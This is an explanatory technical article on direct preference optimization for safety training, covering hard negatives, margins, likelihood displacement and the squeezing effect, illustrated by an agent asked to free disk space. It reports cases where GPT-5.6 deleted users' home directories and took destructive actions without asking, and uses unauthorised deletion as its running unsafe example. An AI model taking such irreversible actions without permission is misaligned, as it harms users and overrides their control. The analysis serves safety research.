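# Hard negatives, preference margins and likelihood displacement in safety preference training

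## Preference pairs, likelihoods and margins

Preference training follows a language model's initial training on large amounts of text. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, mark one of each pair as better, and adjust the model so that the better response becomes more probable relative to the worse one. They use this method to teach safety as well as helpfulness. In a chat, the better response may be to refuse a harmful request. For an agent, which is a model that operates software tools on a user's behalf, the better response may be to ask the user before taking an irreversible step.

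Developers also have to choose the worse response in each pair. The model learns little from an unsafe response it would almost never have produced, but training on one that closely resembles the safe response can make the safe response less likely too. Using realistic, closely matched unsafe responses therefore wastes less training but may increase the risk of weakening the behaviour it was meant to strengthen.

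### Probability, token by token

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever it has written so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and π is the policy, the usual name for a model treated as a probability distribution over responses or actions. Products of many numbers below one become tiny, so researchers use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For example, if each token in a 200-token response has probability 0.9, the probability of the whole response is less than one in a billion, and its natural logarithm is about −21.

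Length alone therefore lowers a response's probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) points out that this can distort comparisons between a long preferred response and a short rejected one. Dividing by length partly corrects this, but a model does not generate text from the length-adjusted probabilities, so it is unclear what can be inferred from them about its behaviour.

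### Trajectories and pairs

An agent's actions are also text, and the same arithmetic applies to them. In one task from ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 multi-step tasks with simulated tools, a user tells an agent that the disk is almost full and asks it to delete files and free as much space as possible. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) used ToolEmu to study safety training. The record of one attempt at a task is called a trajectory. It begins with the user's instruction and continues in rounds. In each round, the agent writes a thought, calls a tool, and receives the tool's output, called an observation. One language model simulates the tools, and another scores the finished trajectory from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness.

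The agent can list the files and ask the user which ones to delete, which is the safe action a developer would mark as chosen. It can delete old files without asking, which is unsafe but also quite likely, since Plaut found that all 19 open-weight models tested typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. It can warn that deletion is permanent and then delete without waiting for an answer, a near miss that looks cautious but still lacks the user's permission. Or it can wipe the user's home directory, which is a blatant failure.

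Blatant failures do happen. In July 2026 OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux described a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Most commonly, the model had been running without protective restrictions, tried to redefine the variable that holds the home directory's location, and deleted the home directory by mistake. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reported that OpenAI called such cases extremely rare, and that the company's documentation describes the model taking destructive actions instead of asking the user.

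To build training pairs, Plaut ran 27 models on all 144 tasks, which gave 3,888 trajectories, and paired trajectories from the same task whenever their scores differed by at least 2 points. For safety training, the chosen trajectory in each pair was the one with the higher safety score. An agent that notices what the request leaves open and offers clear options typically scores 3 for safety, while one that completes the task directly but unsafely scores 0 or 1.

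Two trajectories differ in many ways besides safety. One agent may search a different folder, take more steps or phrase its summary differently, and training on the pair changes the probability of all these behaviors. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) make this objection formally in *SafeBranch*. The training signal from a trajectory pair is a sum, over all steps, of differences between log probabilities that the policy computed in different contexts. They propose comparing two actions at a single safety-critical step instead. At such a step, a safe and an unsafe action are both available, both keep the task on track, and the choice between them determines whether the trajectory is safe. The safe and unsafe actions, together with their shared context, form a branch pair.

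The paper's example is a simulated household robot told to put a peach from the fridge onto a soiled plate. Safety requires wiping the plate first. A branch pair compares "wipe the plate" with "place the peach" when the robot faces the dirty plate. In the case shown, a model trained on whole-trajectory pairs skipped the wipe and put the peach on the soiled plate. This one case illustrates the concern but doesn't establish that whole-trajectory pairs generally fail. For the disk request, the branch point comes after the agent has listed the files. The listing is identical in both branches, and the agent then either asks or deletes.

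Pairs also differ in where their members come from. On-policy data are samples from the model being trained, while off-policy data come from another source, such as a fixed dataset or other models. Most of Plaut's trajectories are off-policy for any given model, since 27 models produced them. The SafeBranch pairs are harder to classify. The model produced both actions, but it wrote the safe one after reading a hint from a critic, and Lee and colleagues delete the hint before training. They used the hint because sampling again without it would probably have repeated the unsafe behaviour, which suggests that the safe action may be improbable once the hint is gone. It is therefore useful to consider how likely the policy was to produce each member of a pair separately.

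### The DPO loss

Most of the relevant experiments use direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced. For one pair, the training procedure minimises

loss = −log σ( β [ log π(y+)/π_ref(y+) − log π(y−)/π_ref(y−) ] )

where y+ is the chosen response and y− the rejected one. Every probability is conditional on the same prompt x, which the formula leaves out for brevity. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy, usually of the policy as it stood before preference training. Each fraction is thus the factor by which a response has become more or less probable since training began. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The coefficient β sets how strongly the method ties the policy to the reference model, with lower values allowing it to move further; Plaut gives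 0.1 as the usual default. At the start the policy equals the reference model, the bracket is zero, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693.

The formula comes from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate reward model on human comparisons. They then train the policy to maximise reward minus β times a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the known optimal policy for this objective, which gives each response its reference probability multiplied by e^(reward/β) and divided by a normalising constant. Solving for the reward gives β log π(y)/π_ref(y) plus a term that depends on the prompt but not on the response. The Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of human comparisons, uses only the difference between two rewards, so the extra term cancels and developers no longer need a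 separate reward model.

After the cancellation, only a difference remains. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) shows that DPO and the related identity preference optimization (IPO) depend on the policy only through the ratio of the chosen-to-rejected odds under the policy to the same odds under the reference model. Suppose the chosen response falls from a probability of 0.20 to 0.10 while the rejected one falls from 0.10 to 0.01. The odds rise from 2 to 10. With β = 0.1, the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.616, although the safe response is now half as likely as before. Other responses have gained the missing 0.19, and the loss for this pair is the same whichever responses those are.

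If the developer had compared every possible response with every other, the differences would determine all the probabilities, because the probabilities must sum to one. But preference datasets often contain only one pair per prompt, which leaves the probabilities almost entirely unconstrained.

### Three quantities called "margin"

The literature uses "margin" or "gap" for at least three quantities. The likelihood gap is log π(y+) minus log π(y−) under the current policy. Lee and colleagues state their safety objective in this form. The implicit reward margin, which DPO passes to the logistic function, is β times the difference between the current policy's likelihood gap and the reference model's. The judged safety gap is the difference between the scores that a human or machine judge gives the two responses, and it does not depend on the policy's probabilities.

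They can disagree even on a single pair. Suppose the chosen action is asking and the rejected one is deleting without asking. In this invented example, the reference model assigns a probability of 0.02 to asking and 0.60 to deleting. After some training, the policy assigns 0.05 to asking and 0.50 to deleting. The judge scores asking 3 and deleting 1.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
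| Judged safety gap | 3 − 1 | +2 |
| Implicit reward margin, β = 0.1 | 0.1 × [log(0.05/0.50) − log(0.02/0.60)] | +0.11 |
| Likelihood gap | log 0.05 − log 0.50 | −2.30 |

The judge labelled the pair correctly, the implicit reward margin has grown from zero, and the loss has fallen to 0.64, but the agent still deletes ten times as often as it asks. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "undesirable solution space" for the set of policies whose likelihood gap between the chosen and rejected responses is better than the reference model's but still negative. Such policies exist whenever the reference model favours the rejected response, and DPO rewards the relative improvement without requiring the gap to become positive.

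Chen and colleagues showed that the policy ranks a pair correctly only when the loss is −log σ(βc) or less, where c is the amount by which the reference model's log probability for the rejected response exceeds that for the chosen one. In the disk example, c is 3.4 and the threshold is 0.54. Long responses can have much larger differences. With c = 30, the threshold is about 0.05, and training may well stop before the loss gets that low. When Chen and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia on a public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, the loss fell steadily, but at the lowest validation loss the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. They argue that ranking accuracy matters more in practice than the sign of the implicit reward margin, because people sample text from the policy and not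 from its ratio to a reference model. They do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's overall quality.

Judged gaps also differ from implicit margins in real data. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found only a weak correlation between the two in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Some pairs with large positive implicit margins had strongly negative judged gaps. When the two disagree, the judge may be wrong. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a pair in which a reward model favoured the wrong answer by 6.2 points, while the policy's implicit margin of −5.5 correctly favoured the other. These judges scored general quality, not safety, so the numbers do not carry over to agent safety data. But a large judged gap does not show that the pair is easy for the policy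 or that the label is right.

### Two senses of "hard negative"

A negative is a rejected response, and "hard negative" can mean two things. It may mean a response that is likely under the policy, so that training targets mistakes the model really makes. Or it may mean a response similar to the chosen one, so that the pair isolates the detail that separates safe from unsafe. These properties are often conflated, but a response can have one without the other.

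| | Similar to asking first | Distinct from asking first |
|---|---|---|
| **Likely under the policy** | Warn, then delete without waiting (a policy that has learned to warn) | Delete old files without asking |
| **Unlikely under the policy** | Warn, then delete without waiting (a policy that rarely warns) | Wipe the home directory |

The near miss appears twice because its place depends on the policy. An agent that usually deletes immediately will rarely warn first. After some safety training, warning and then deleting may become one of its most common mistakes, so a pair that was unlikely when the developer built it would then be likely.

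How similar two responses are depends on what one measures. Warning and then deleting resembles asking in its wording and apparent caution, but it has the same effect on the disk as deleting without a warning. As the GPT-5.6 accidents show, a command that removes a temporary folder may differ only in its path from one that destroys a home directory. Some researchers compare the model's internal representations of the two responses instead of their surface features. The CHES score in *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), for example, measures how similar those representations are.

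"Difficult" has further meanings. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) measures difficulty by the implicit reward margin, and for Chen and colleagues a hard-to-learn pair is one that the reference model ranks badly wrong. Because these meanings differ, a result about "hard" pairs in one paper may not apply to "hard" pairs in another.

### Likelihood displacement

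Because DPO constrains only the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, the chosen response can become less probable even as the loss falls. Razin and colleagues named this likelihood displacement. By their definition, it occurs on a dataset when both the preference loss and the average log probability of the chosen responses fall, and for a single pair when that pair's chosen response becomes less probable. A dataset may therefore show no displacement on average and still contain pairs where it occurs.

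Displacement is benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one. If "Which of these files may I delete?" loses probability to "Please tell me which files you no longer need", the agent is as safe as before. Because π(y+) is the probability of one exact wording, it can fall without the agent asking less often. Displacement is catastrophic when the probability goes to substantially worse responses, such as deleting immediately. One explanation for where the probability goes is the squeezing effect, in which reducing the probability of an unlikely output moves probability to the outputs that are already most likely under the policy.

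Razin and colleagues produced both forms in a simple setting, where each run used a single prompt asking whether the model agreed with a statement, and each response was one token. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and the tokens that became more likely included "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that replaced it included variants such as lower-case "yes". A developer who logged only the chosen token's probability would have seen it collapse in both models and could not have told which one had reversed its answer.

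## What the loss implies about very unlikely rejected actions

A pair that rejects an action the policy almost never takes does little to change the policy's behaviour. At the start of training, the action's low probability does not reduce the weight DPO gives the pair, so the common explanation that such pairs get little weight is wrong at that stage. An update that pushes the action's probability down can also lower the probability of safe actions.

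### The gradient and its weight

Let m be the implicit reward margin, so that the DPO loss for one pair is −log σ(m). The derivative of this loss with respect to m is −σ(−m). The reference model's terms are constants and drop out. The chain rule then gives

gradient of loss = −βσ(−m) × [ ∇log π(y+) − ∇log π(y−) ]

Gradient descent raises the log probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, scaling both changes by the same weight, βσ(−m), which lies between 0 and β. The weight shrinks as the policy separates the pair better than the reference model does, and grows towards β as the policy separates it worse. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derive the same weight as β(1 − a), where a = σ(m), and note that it makes updates smaller for pairs that are already well separated. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, treats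 it as a learning rate that adapts to each pair.

Because m measures change since the reference model, it is 0 at the first step and the weight is β/2 for every pair. With β = 0.1, the weight is 0.05 whether the rejected action has a probability of 0.7 or one in a million. Mouiche and Bahi (2026) similarly note in *Gradient-Gated DPO* that the rejected half of the update does not explicitly account for whether the response is already extremely improbable.

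Losses without a reference model behave differently. Ren and Sutherland also analyse sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), which pushes a pair apart only while its likelihood gap is below a threshold δ. Suppose δ is 1, asking the user has a probability of 0.20 and wiping the home directory has a probability of 0.01. The likelihood gap is log 20, or about 3.0, so SLiC's preference term has no gradient from the first step, though its supervised term still acts. If the rejected action is instead deleting old files, with a probability of 0.70, the gap is about −1.25, so the preference term pushes the pair apart.

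Removing the reference terms from the DPO formula changes the weight to βσ(−β × likelihood gap), which falls smoothly as the gap grows. A long unsafe response whose log probability starts 30 below that of the safe one then gets a weight of 0.0047 at the first step, compared with 0.05 under DPO. Easy negatives therefore start with little weight under losses that use the raw likelihood gap, but not under DPO.

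### Why the signal is still weak

In an invented example, the agent handling the disk request has listed the files and must choose its next action. Its policy assigns probability 0.20 to asking the user, 0.70 to deleting old files without asking, 0.01 to wiping the home directory, and 0.09 to doing something else. For now, we treat each action as a single token.

Training can take very little probability away from wiping. Even if it eliminated wiping and all of that probability went to asking, the agent would ask 21% of the time instead of 20%.

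The pair's margin can also grow with almost no change in behaviour, because it depends on the logarithms of the probabilities. If the probability of wiping falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the margin grows by β × 4.6, or 0.46 when β is 0.1. It grows by the same amount if the probability of deleting old files falls from 0.70 to 0.007, even though that moves 0.69 of the probability and the first change moves less than 0.01.

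In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) plot the loss for a reference model that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. The loss is lowest where the rejected response's probability approaches zero, largely regardless of the chosen response's probability. With β = 0.1, a policy that gives the chosen response 0.99 and the rejected one 0.01 has a loss of 0.55. A policy that gives them 0.04 and 0.0001 has a lower loss, 0.49, although it produces the chosen response a tenth as often as the reference model. In this example, the chosen response can add at most log(1/0.4), or 0.92, to the quantity that β multiplies, while the rejected response's contribution has no upper limit.

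### Saturation

The weight falls as the margin grows, and on long responses this can happen quickly. If training lowers the log probability of each token in a 300-token rejected response by 0.1, each token becomes about 10% less likely, and the log probability of the whole response falls by 30. If β is 0.1 and the chosen response's probability stays the same, then m = 3 and σ(−m) drops from 0.5 to 0.047. The weight is now less than a tenth of its starting value, even though the agent is no more likely to produce the chosen response than before.

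The margin is also 3 if the rejected response's log probability falls by 50 and the chosen one's by 20. The loss and the weight are the same as in the first case, but the chosen response is about 500 million times less likely than under the reference model. When a pair is saturated, training may therefore have made that exact safe response more likely, left its probability unchanged, or made it extremely unlikely.

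Short actions saturate much more slowly. If the log probability of a single action falls by 30, the action has become about ten trillion times less likely. When the probability of wiping falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, σ(−m) only drops from 0.5 to 0.39, so the update keeps more than three-quarters of its original weight after the action has practically disappeared. This matters when comparing training on whole trajectories with training on branch pairs. A trajectory pair can saturate through many tiny changes spread over hundreds of tokens, but a branch pair may contain only a brief command or question, so its update can keep most of its weight even when the rejected action is already very unlikely.

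A larger coefficient β gives every pair a larger weight at first but makes the weight fall sooner as the bracket in the loss grows. When the bracket reaches 10, the weight is 0.027 with β = 0.1 and 0.0033 with β = 0.5.

### The squeezing effect

Training a model to make an already unlikely action even less likely can be harmful as well as wasteful. At each step, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so changing one logit changes every token's probability.

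Suppose the update only lowers the log probability of the rejected action. The derivative of log π(y−) is 1 − π(y−) with respect to the rejected action's own logit, and −π(k) with respect to the logit of any other action k. A gradient step of size η therefore lowers the rejected logit by η(1 − π(y−)) and raises the logit of each other action k by ηπ(k), so the most likely of them gets the largest increase.

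With η = 1, pushing down only "wipe" has this effect on the example policy:

| Action | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.14 |
| Delete old files | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.80 |
| Wipe the home directory | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |
| Other | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.06 |

The update lowered the probability that the agent wipes the home directory by 0.008, but raised the probability that it deletes old files without permission by 0.10. Most of that increase came from asking for permission, which fell by 0.06 even though the update did not target it.

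Ren explains this through the denominator of the softmax. An action becomes less probable if its own logit falls, or if the other logits rise and increase the denominator. Exponentials grow faster at higher values, so a given increase adds most to the denominator when it is made to the largest logit. Lowering only the logit for wiping would have left asking very slightly more likely than before, at 0.201, so the squeeze comes entirely from the increases in the other logits.

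If the update instead pushes down "delete old files" by a step of the same size, its probability falls from 0.70 to 0.60 and the probability of asking rises from 0.20 to 0.28. The direction changes because, for a small step, another action gains only if its probability exceeds a threshold, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of all actions minus the probability of the rejected action. The sum of squares is high when a distribution is concentrated on a few outcomes, and here it is 0.54. The threshold is therefore 0.53 when wiping is rejected, and only deleting old files exceeds it. If deleting old files is rejected instead, the threshold is negative, so every other action gains.

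Ren and Sutherland identify two guarantees and three trends for a negative update of this kind. They prove the guarantees for a simple classifier in which training changes only the final layer:

- The probability of the rejected output falls.
- The most likely of the other outputs becomes more likely.
- Outputs that were already likely tend to gain, and unlikely ones tend to lose. This is a trend with no guarantee for any particular output.
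- A more concentrated distribution squeezes more. In the extreme case, every output except the most likely one loses probability.
- A less likely rejected output makes the squeeze stronger.

They illustrate these with a classifier that has 50 classes. In the first case, the classes are about equally likely, and when the update pushes one down, the others share its probability evenly. In the second, the classifier gives higher probability to classes 5 to 11, and the update pushes down class 11, the most likely. Its probability moves to classes 6, 9 and 10, and the rest hardly change. In the third, the update to the same classifier instead pushes down class 42, which starts at about one in 100,000. Class 11 rises sharply, and every other class falls, including 6, 9 and 10. The pattern is more pronounced with 1,000 classes. Mouiche and Bahi reproduced these cases. Because the effect appears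 in a classifier, it does not depend on anything specific to language.

Ren and Sutherland use this to explain why on-policy pairs often work better. On-policy rejected responses are usually fairly likely, whereas the policy may assign almost no probability to off-policy ones. In agent safety training, a blatant failure written to make the contrast obvious may well be unlikely enough that training against it does damage.

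A step size of 1 exaggerates the effect of any single update. With β = 0.1, DPO's weight at the start of training is 0.05, so at a learning rate of 1 it would take roughly twenty updates to move the logits this far. Language models are trained at far lower learning rates, over many updates and with many parameters. The example shows the direction in which probability moves but doesn't predict how far it will move in a real run.

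### How strong the push is

Some researchers argue that the gradient on a rejected response grows without limit as the response becomes less likely. In *InfoPO*, Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025) write the rejected part of the gradient as ∇π(y−)/π(y−) and argue that it becomes extremely large as π(y−) approaches zero. Cho and colleagues find the same factor of 1/π(y−) when they differentiate the loss with respect to the probability itself, and they warn of unbounded updates.

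But training changes probabilities only indirectly, through the parameters that set the logits. The derivative of a softmax probability with respect to its own logit is π(y−)(1 − π(y−)), and dividing by π(y−) leaves 1 − π(y−), which is never more than 1. For a single token, the vector of logit changes has length at most √2 per unit step. In the example, that length is 1.23 for wiping and 0.37 for deleting old files, so the unlikely action is pushed harder, but only by a factor of about three. For longer responses, the limit grows with the number of tokens.

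The logarithm in DPO keeps the push strong when the rejected action is rare. Two papers on reinforcement learning, *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) and *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025), analyse updates that lower the probability of an undesired token instead of its log probability. They also find that each alternative's logit rises in proportion to its current probability, but with these updates the increase is also multiplied by the probability of the undesired token. For an action with probability 0.01, the push is therefore a hundred times weaker than with a log-probability update of the same step size. DPO has no safeguard against large negative gradients where the policy's probability is small, whereas Ren and Sutherland observe that the loss in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm often used for RLHF, automatically avoids them.

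### The full pair update

The update considered so far only pushes the rejected action down. A DPO update also pushes the chosen action up, which cancels much of the squeezing effect when both actions are single tokens in the same context.

Suppose a policy stores an independent logit for each action, as in a lookup table. Raising log π(ask) lowers every other logit in proportion to its probability, and lowering log π(wipe) raises them by the same amounts, so these changes cancel exactly. With a step size of 1 again, the net update raises the chosen logit by 1, lowers the rejected logit by 1, and leaves the others unchanged.

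| Action | Before | Prefer "ask" to "wipe" | Prefer "ask" to "delete old files" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Delete old files | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Wipe the home directory | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| Other | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Training on either pair makes asking more likely, but the size of the increase depends heavily on the rejected action. Raising the logit for asking by 1 and changing nothing else would bring its probability to 0.405. Also rejecting "wipe" adds only 0.002, while rejecting "delete old files" instead adds 0.20. When "wipe" is the rejected action, almost all the learning comes from the chosen action, so the agent would have learned nearly as much from imitating the safe example.

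DPO's margin and loss are the same in both cases. The log odds of the chosen over the rejected action have risen by 2 in each, so with β = 0.1 both margins are 0.2 and both losses are 0.60. A developer watching the margin could not tell that one pair left the probability of unauthorised deletion at 0.52 and the other lowered it to 0.29.

In this table, the chosen action always gains probability, however unlikely the rejected action is and however large the step. So the squeezing effect alone cannot explain likelihood displacement when both responses are single tokens with independent logits. Real policies differ from the table in two ways.

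First, responses are sequences, and after their first differing token they no longer share a context. Suppose the safe response begins with "Which" and the unsafe one with "rm", the command that deletes files. At that first token, the two updates act on the same distribution and cancel as above. At the next token of the unsafe response, the context already contains "rm", so the negative update has no matching update from the safe response, and squeezing can occur. Squeezing would raise the probability of the most likely alternative continuation after "rm", which may delete a different folder.

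The second is that a language model uses the same parameters in every context. Once the chosen and rejected responses diverge, the negative pushes are no longer cancelled, and through the shared parameters they can lower the probability of the chosen response. If the model instead had a separate table for every possible sequence of preceding tokens, those pushes would affect only contexts that the chosen response never reaches, and the chosen response would still become more likely.

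Ren and Sutherland describe this spread by splitting the effect of one update into three factors. The loss determines how strongly the update pushes on the logits of the training example. A similarity term, computed from the model's gradients, determines how much of that push reaches another response. A final term accounts for probabilities having to sum to one. In DPO, the pushes from the chosen and rejected responses each have their own similarity term. A response that resembles the rejected one more than the chosen one may therefore lose probability even if it appears in neither. The analysis assumes that the relative influence of training examples on each other stays fairly stable during training.

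They say the two pushes cancel when the contexts are identical and squeezing still dominates when the contexts are dissimilar, but they leave the cases in between to future work. Those cases are common in safety training, where a near miss may share most of its wording with the safe action. The outcome in such cases depends on how similarly the model represents the two responses. Measuring how often squeezing happens in language models requires experiments that record the probabilities during training.

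### Does the weight protect against easy negatives?

The factor βσ(−m) shrinks as a pair becomes well separated, which reduces DPO's updates on easy negatives. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that this reduction is too small in practice. The paper studies vision-language models, which take images as well as text, but its argument applies to any DPO training.

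They accept that if the rejected response's log probability falls without bound while the chosen response's stays fixed, the margin m grows without bound and both the weight and the gradient go to zero. They are more concerned about moderately easy negatives, for which they put a = σ(m) between 0.8 and 0.99, leaving a weight between 1% and 20% of β. They argue that the underlying gradient from the rejected response can be large and noisy, so even this small weight can disturb training.

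The conclusion is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues argue for it by treating a low probability as a large margin. They describe moderately easy negatives as having log probabilities between about −10 and −5, and say that with β between 0.1 and 1 this puts a very close to 1. But at the first training step a is 0.5 for all of these negatives, whatever their log probability. With β = 0.1, the bracket in the loss has to grow by about 14 for a to reach 0.8, and by 46 for it to reach 0.99. A rejected response that fell from a probability of 1 to a log probability of −10 would contribute only 10 to that growth. Their range for a is realistic when β is close to 1, because the bracket then has to grow by only 1.4 to 4.6.

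They also say that the protection is particularly weak at high β. This is true if a is fixed, because the weight is β(1 − a). But for a given change in the log probabilities, a higher β also brings a closer to 1, so after a large change the weight is smaller than at a lower β, as in the comparison of β = 0.1 and β = 0.5 above.

Correcting the simplification strengthens the case against relying on the weight. At the start of training, the weight is half of β, which is larger than anywhere in the range that worries Zhang and colleagues, so it does not protect an improbable rejected action. It protects the action only after the policy has pushed the action's probability down much further, which may take a very long time for a short action. Zhang and colleagues, like Mouiche and Bahi, therefore propose reducing the rejected term according to how likely the response is under the current policy,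 instead of relying on the margin alone.

When the weight does fall, the protection also weakens the push towards the chosen response, because the same number multiplies both. In the 300-token example, the change in the rejected response alone brings m to 3. From then on, the pair pushes the agent towards asking with less than a tenth of its original weight, although the agent is no more likely to ask than it was at the start.

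## What theory says about rejected actions that resemble the chosen one

Training against a rejected action that closely resembles the chosen one can make the chosen one less likely too, because the model uses the same parameters to produce both. Several analyses derive this effect from the gradient. In all of them, similarity raises the risk but doesn't guarantee the effect, which also depends on how strongly training pushes on each response.

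### Responses that differ in one token

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (*Smaug*, 2024) gave an early explanation based on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. According to Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, 2024), Pal and colleagues observed that DPO lowered the log probability of chosen responses when the two responses in each pair were only a few edits apart. Hu and colleagues describe the remedy in *Smaug* as an extra factor in the loss that keeps the chosen response likely. Yuan and colleagues adopted the assumptions in *Smaug* and worked out what one DPO step does to each token.

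Suppose an agent writes a structured tool call with an "ask_first" field, which is "true" in the safe call and "false" in the unsafe one. Everything before and after that value is the same in both calls, including a long list of files.

Before the split, the two calls have the same tokens in the same contexts, so the upward and downward pushes cancel exactly. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAB-PO* that DPO therefore does nothing to make these shared tokens more likely, even when the model is unsure of them.

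Where the chosen and rejected responses split, training raises one token and lowers another in the same context. For a step of size 1, ignoring the weight that multiplies every term, the log probability of "true" rises by 1 − π(true) + π(false). If "true" has a probability of 0.6 and "false" 0.3, the increase is 0.7. Yuan and colleagues print the two probabilities with opposite signs, but the log probability of "true" rises under either version.

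After the split, the two calls contain the same tokens in different contexts. Suppose the next token has a probability of 0.9 after "true" and 0.8 after "false". The push on a token's own logit is one minus its probability, so the safe call raises this logit by 0.1 and the unsafe call lowers it by 0.2. If a change in one context carries over fully to the other, the logit falls by 0.1 overall, while those of the alternatives rise. With a single alternative, the token's log probability in the safe call drops by 0.02. Thirty-five such tokens cancel the gain at the split, and with a longer list of files the safe call as a whole becomes less likely. Yuan and colleagues found the same dependence on the length of the shared ending when they trained the small model GPT-2 on short sentence pairs.

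The argument holds only if the model assigns higher probability to the shared tokens after the chosen token than after the rejected one. If we swap the two probabilities in the example, each shared token gains 0.04 instead. The assumption seems reasonable for a model that has already learned to imitate the safe calls. But an agent that habitually deletes without asking could well assign higher probability to the shared tokens after "false", and then those tokens would help raise the probability of the safe call.

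Even when the safe call becomes more likely overall, most of the update may go to tokens that don't matter. Fodeh and colleagues study extracting structured records from text. In their two datasets, the tokens that decide whether a record is correct average 20.0% and 13.4% of the output. The rest are brackets, field names and similar formatting, whose gradients need not cancel after the split. The margin can also grow while an important token in the chosen response becomes less likely, provided the other tokens compensate.

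Edit distance is easy to compute, but it measures differences in wording, not in how the model represents the two responses. Razin and colleagues found that it did not predict displacement on ordinary preference data.

### When the chosen response falls

Yuan and colleagues also give a condition that covers pairs of any kind. Write g+ for the gradient of log π(y+) and g− for the gradient of log π(y−). After one small DPO step,

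change in log π(y+) ≈ C × ( ‖g+‖² − g+·g− )

change in log π(y−) ≈ C × ( g+·g− − ‖g−‖² )

where C is the learning rate times the DPO weight. The dot product g+·g− measures how far the two gradients point in the same direction. The chosen response becomes less likely when this product exceeds ‖g+‖². The rejected response becomes *more* likely when it exceeds ‖g−‖², which is a separate danger in safety training. In every case the log probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one changes by C‖g+ − g−‖², which is never negative, so the margin gives no sign of either problem.

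Let ρ be the cosine similarity of g+ and g−, the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities. The chosen response's probability falls when ρ is greater than ‖g+‖/‖g−‖. Because ρ can't exceed 1, this happens only when the rejected response has the longer gradient, however similar the responses are, and Yuan and colleagues report that they often observed longer gradients for rejected responses.

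Gradient size connects the two senses of "hard negative". Unlikely responses and long responses generally have larger gradients. So, other things being equal, a rejected response that resembles the chosen one is more likely to lower the chosen response's probability when the policy rarely produces the rejected response. A safe response that is already very likely has a small gradient, which makes its probability easier to lower.

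### Hidden embeddings and unembeddings

To explain which features of two responses make their gradients align, which the gradient condition leaves open, Razin and colleagues split the model into two parts. A neural network maps the text so far to a list of numbers, the hidden embedding h. An output matrix W then turns h into logits. W has one row per vocabulary token, called the token's unembedding, and the logit of token z is the dot product W_z·h.

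The analysis makes two simplifications. It treats every hidden embedding as a parameter that training can move freely, ignoring the network that computes it. It also uses gradient flow, the limit in which training steps become infinitely small, so the results are rates of change at a given moment.

Take a pair whose responses are single tokens, and write W+ and W− for their unembeddings. Training moves the hidden embedding in the direction W+ − W−. It also adds a multiple of h to the chosen token's unembedding and subtracts the same multiple from the rejected token's. Razin and colleagues prove that the log probability of the chosen token then changes at a rate proportional to

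(1 − π+)‖W+‖² + π−‖W−‖² + (1 − π+ + π−)‖h‖²
− (1 − π+ + π−) W+·W−
− Σ π(z) W_z·(W+ − W−)

where π+ and π− are the probabilities of the two tokens and the sum runs over all other tokens z. Nothing on the top line can be negative. The middle line pulls the chosen token down when the two unembeddings are similar. The bottom line pulls it down when other likely tokens align with W+ − W−, because they gain from the same movement of h.

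If the hidden embedding h is held fixed and only the unembedding matrix W is trained, the rate reduces to the ‖h‖² term, so the chosen token's probability cannot fall. This matches the lookup-table case. Razin and colleagues conclude that a complete explanation of displacement must include how the hidden embeddings move.

The next theorem identifies which tokens gain most. For any token z other than the chosen and rejected ones, the rate is W_z·(W+ − W−) plus a constant that is the same for all such tokens. The tokens that gain most are therefore those whose unembeddings align most with the difference between the chosen and rejected unembeddings. When the chosen and rejected tokens are close in meaning, the subtraction removes much of what they share, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the chosen token. Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can therefore raise the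 probability of "Yes".

### Three actions in two dimensions

In a small invented example of the arithmetic, the agent has three one-token actions, each with a two-coordinate unembedding, and only the hidden vector changes.

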